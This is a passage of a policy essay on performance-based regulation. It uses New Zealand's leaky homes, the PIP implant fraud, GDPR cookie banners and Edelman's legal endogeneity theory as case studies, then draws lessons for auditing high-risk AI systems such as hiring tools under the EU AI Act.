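New Zealand replaced its detailed building standards with a code of required results, in force from 1 January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the aim was to make building more innovative and efficient. The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage, but it did not specify how much dampness was undue.

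A government agency, the Building Industry Authority, published some approved ways to meet the code. Builders could use a different method if the local council, or a private certifier they hired instead, accepted that it would work. Certifiers and councils looked at drawings and visited building sites, but nobody measured whether water was getting into the finished walls, and rot could take years to show.

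Several building practices changed at about the same time. Builders began fixing plastered cladding directly to the wooden frame, with no gap behind it to let water drain and air circulate. Flat roofs without eaves became fashionable, so more rain reached the walls. A revised timber standard also let builders use untreated pine for the frames. A small leak does limited damage to treated timber, and untreated timber lasts well if it stays dry, but untreated frames behind leaky cladding rotted. A certifier who judged each product separately could easily miss the danger.

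*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the financial liability, about 6% of the country's annual output. Higher estimates reached NZ$33 billion, assuming that 110,000 homes would cost an average of NZ$300,000 each to repair or replace. Owners could sue, but many building companies had closed, so councils and the owners themselves bore much of the cost.

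The government corrected the system after an official inquiry in 2002. The Building Act 2004 abolished the Building Industry Authority and gave its work to a government department. It also ended the private certifier scheme, required councils to earn accreditation before they could approve buildings, and introduced licences for builders. New official guidance partly returned to prescribing methods, calling for treated timber and, on riskier designs, a drained gap behind the cladding.

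Zuccollo and Hensen report that many people see the episode as a textbook example of how not to write performance-based rules. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* puts much of the blame on how the country ran the new system. Local authorities applied the code separately, and the people who could change it received little information about failures. Insurance and lawsuits did not help much because insurers and courts could not identify and price the main causes of leaks in advance.

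The problem was wider than one country. *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007) examined similar regulation of buildings, food and nuclear plants, and found gaps in accountability that could let regulated firms gain subtle influence over their regulators. But walls can also leak under a more prescriptive code, as Vancouver's similar crisis with apartment blocks showed in the same period. The New Zealand code seems to have made the mistake easier to repeat, because each builder could adopt a new method before anyone knew how the last few hundred houses had held up.

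### PIP breast implants

Under a 1993 EU directive, medical devices had to be safe for patients when used as intended. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, chose the design and materials of its silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, examined the design documents and audited PIP's quality system. This allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants, declaring that they met EU rules.

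PIP had approval to use medical-grade gel from Nusil, but it filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors. TÜV Rheinland always announced its visits in advance and did not test the implants. In 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, French health inspectors went to the factory and discovered the fraud.

An auditor could have exposed it much earlier from the firm's purchase records, without cutting open an implant. For example, a factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only 5 tonnes from the approved supplier, the rest must have come from somewhere else.

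A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her PIP implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body. In February 2017, in case C-219/15, the Court answered that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. National law would decide whether a patient could claim damages from a notified body that failed to do so. According to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017), the case heavily influenced the revision of the EU's device rules. Those rules now require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

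Schmitt lost her own case in Germany later that year. French courts took more than a decade over the same question.

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Lower court | Held it liable and ordered it to pay millions of euros |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Cleared it, so hundreds of women had to repay damages |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, the highest civil court | Overturned the 2015 ruling and ordered a retrial |
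| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Ordered it to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Gave four decisions after appeal courts had reached conflicting results |
| January and June 2024 | Cour de cassation | Held that a certifier could be liable for not making surprise visits or inspections that the facts called for |

TÜV Rheinland maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. A court cleared the company in 2015, overturning a finding of negligence. The Cour de cassation disagreed in 2018, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), reasoning that because TÜV Rheinland's subcontractor had said it checked PIP's raw material records, it should have followed up on what they contained. In 2021, appeal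 judges called the mismatch between the gel PIP bought and the implants it made "obvious", as DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports.

French criminal courts also recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud when they convicted PIP's executives, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. The two findings are compatible, since a manufacturer can deceive an auditor who should have noticed the fraud. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns certifiers that a manufacturer's fraud may not protect them if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it. The 2024 rulings, listed in the Chambers guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), came 14 years after PIP closed.

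### Cookie banners

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get a visitor's consent before storing cookies on their device, unless the cookies are strictly necessary. Cookies are small files that can track the visitor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Neither law describes a banner or a button for obtaining consent.

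In April 2018 IAB Europe, the trade body for online advertising, published its Transparency and Consent Framework. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) explains how it works. A vendor supplies a website with a banner. When a visitor clicks, the software stores a short code, called a consent string, in the browser. The string records which purposes and which advertisers the visitor accepted, and which vendor collected the choice. Advertisers on the page can then request the string and act on it. By October 2019, 117 banner suppliers and 550 advertisers had registered.

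*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the designs of consent banners from the five largest vendors on 680 popular British websites in September 2019. Only 11.8% of the sites met the study's three minimum conditions: consent took a deliberate act, rejecting everything was as easy as accepting it, and no optional box was already ticked. Half had no "reject all" button. Among banners that listed advertisers and other outside partners, the median number listed was 315, and reading the descriptions would have taken about half an hour on an average site.

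The researchers also tested whether design changes people's answers by giving 40 people a browser extension that inserted banners into the pages they visited. Taking the reject button off the first screen raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants never went beyond the first screen in 93% of their interactions, which may explain why the position of a button matters so much. They lived in the United States and most were students, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

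Matte and colleagues examined the consent strings behind the banners. Of the 1,426 European sites they found using the framework, 141 recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. They tested 560 of the sites in more detail and found at least one suspected violation on 304 (54%). Of the 560, 27 recorded full consent after the visitor had refused. A visitor to one of these 27 sites could click "reject" and not know that the site had recorded consent for every advertiser.

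Banners have slowly improved since then. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used web archives to follow 2,479 sites in 30 countries that had banners throughout the period. The share of these sites offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.9% in 2018 to 30.7% in 2024. The archives miss some banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

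One jump came in 2022, just after the French data protection authority had penalised Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Countries whose regulators had published guidance on cookie banners tended to have better banners. This correlation, across 23 countries, doesn't prove that the guidance improved them, because a country that cares about privacy may produce both guidance and better banners. One of the paper's authors also works for the French authority. Still, the study found little sign that vendors had pushed their customers towards lawful designs, while a privacy group's complaints against sites using one large vendor, OneTrust, had a visible effect within months.

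In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority also acted against the framework itself, fining IAB Europe €250,000 and giving it two months to produce a compliance plan, according to the authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case*. IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court put questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In March 2024, in case C-604/22, the Court of Justice ruled that a consent string can be personal data and that IAB Europe can share legal responsibility for it.

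On 14 May 2025 the Belgian court annulled the authority's decision and issued its own decision with the same fine, according to Lexgo's *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025). The court held IAB Europe jointly responsible for processing consent strings within its framework, but not for everything advertisers do afterwards. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed the ruling as confirmation of its "limited role". Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* notes that the court did not directly address the duties of the other companies involved.

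The law on cookies has not changed yet, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed that browsers automatically send each visitor's choice and that websites obey it. Nouwens and colleagues note that an earlier browser system, P3P, failed partly because no law required browser makers to support it. According to Dachwitz's *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026), Germany and Google wanted the Commission's proposed article removed.

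The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 without it. They would exempt six purposes from consent and make sites wait four months before asking again after a visitor refuses (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Until the two agree, most people will be asked for consent through a banner that an advertising body helped to shape.

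### Edelman's theory: when a procedure becomes proof

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how firms' own procedures can come to define compliance with the law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without explaining what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these as good practice, and employers began to cite them in court. Judges increasingly accepted the existence of such measures as evidence that the employer had treated people fairly. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

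In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the idea on about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time. A later study, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. It found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures without examining whether they worked. This indicates that having a procedure could matter more than its effect, though it doesn't prove that the winning employers had discriminated, because the opinions contain only the evidence that reached the judge.

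The theory does not fit the car rule, because a carmaker can't answer a failed crash test by producing its safety policy. The danger there was narrower. The legal measure of safety covered only one size of person, so for years engineers could satisfy it with an airbag that killed children.

In New Zealand, people came to treat approval by a council or certifier as evidence that a house was dry, as Edelman's theory would predict. Courts did not defer to these approvals, because no certificate could outweigh the physical evidence of rot, and they held councils liable for what they had approved.

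Courts deferred for longer in the PIP case. The company's breast implants carried a CE mark because its quality system had been approved, and in 2015 appeal judges cleared TÜV Rheinland, accepting that the certifier had done its job. The Schmitt ruling left much of this deference in place, since a notified body could normally rely on the manufacturer's procedures. French judges stopped deferring only after the fraud had become public and they had the purchase records.

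Cookie consent began much as Edelman describes. A trade body offered a way to meet a vague legal standard, and websites treated having a banner as having consent. But regulators and courts examined what the banners contained. Anyone could open a website and count the buttons, and Matte and colleagues could read the consent string. The advertising industry's influence survives mainly in the banner format, which lawmakers did not design but whose details they are still debating.

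On this evidence, judges defer most readily when they can't see the result. It is much easier to show a court a rotten beam or a missing button than to establish why an employer chose one applicant over another. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's work, asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. The four cases suggest one condition, that someone outside the firm can compare the procedure with its results.

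### Which features does AI share?

| Case | What the approver examined | Who else could check | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash protection | Forces on a dummy, against legal limits | NHTSA, by buying and crashing the car | Federal data on fatal crashes |
| New Zealand houses | Drawings and building work, against a general description | Hardly anyone, once the walls were closed | Rot, years later |
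| PIP implants | Design documents and a quality system | Health inspectors, by visiting the factory | Ruptures inside patients |
| Cookie banners | Nothing, because sites needed no approval | Anyone with a browser and some technical skill | Researchers and campaigners |

Researchers could measure cookie banners within weeks, but most banners in Dimova and colleagues' sample still had no reject option in 2024, so measurement alone was not enough. NHTSA had the power to act on its measurements and a limit set in law to enforce. Data protection authorities also had the power to act, but they had to work out what "freely given" consent meant for a button, and they did not all agree. Italy's regulator, for instance, discouraged giving refusal an equal place on the first screen.

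Commercial incentives mattered too. Car buyers wanted air bags, so a better bag could help sell a car. A website that made it easy to refuse tracking lost advertising income, and PIP saved money on every implant it filled with the wrong gel. In New Zealand and at PIP, firms also paid the bodies that examined them.

The rules for high-risk AI are vague in the same way as the New Zealand building code. They require "appropriate" accuracy, which is closer to the code's "undue dampness" than to a crash-test limit such as a head injury score of 1,000. An authority could confirm a hiring tool's error rate and still have no legal limit to compare it with.

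AI's errors can also stay hidden. An applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system rarely finds out, whereas a woman with a ruptured implant sees a doctor. Providers must monitor their systems and report serious incidents, but this will not give authorities data comparable to NHTSA's crash data, which include every death whether or not the carmaker reports it.

AI products also combine parts from different suppliers. A hiring tool may use one firm's language model, another firm's software for reading CVs and an employer's own cut-off score. Each part may pass its own tests while the combination fails, as happened with cladding and untreated timber. AI also changes faster than cars do. NHTSA could compare thousands of nearly identical vehicles over several years, but a provider may replace the model behind a hiring tool several times in one year.

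The PIP case is the most relevant to EN 18286, because TÜV Rheinland also audited a quality system and not the product. The AI Act gives notified bodies more power than TÜV Rheinland used. When they examine biometric systems, they can ask for further evidence and run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. But they will not examine hiring or credit software.

The presumption of conformity makes Edelman's theory more relevant to the AI Act. American judges came to defer to employers' structures case by case, whereas the Act requires authorities to defer from the start to a provider who follows a cited standard. The Commission reviews the text of a standard, which is how it caught the weak clauses in EN 18031, but even when the procedure in the text is sound, the review can't show how one provider's tool will treat older applicants. Under New York's Local Law 144, too, a published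 audit can substitute for a fair tool.

Marking AI-generated content is a more hopeful case because outsiders can test it without permission, as they can with cookie banners. They can generate an image, upload it and see whether the mark survives. If the comparison holds, these tests will reveal failures early, and improvement will depend on whether authorities specify what counts as a failure and fine those responsible.

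For hiring tools, an authority could copy more of the crash test. It could assemble a secret set of applications from people whose qualifications experienced recruiters agreed on, including enough older applicants, parents returning to work and others whom a tool might treat worse. It could then buy access to each tool on the market, as NHTSA buys cars, and run the same applications through all of them. Recruiters would disagree about some applicants, and a tool built for warehouses would need a different set from one built for hospitals. The authority could still compare providers on the same measure, which it cannot do while each firm writes its own test. Lawmakers would then have figures to use if they wanted to replace "appropriate" with a number.
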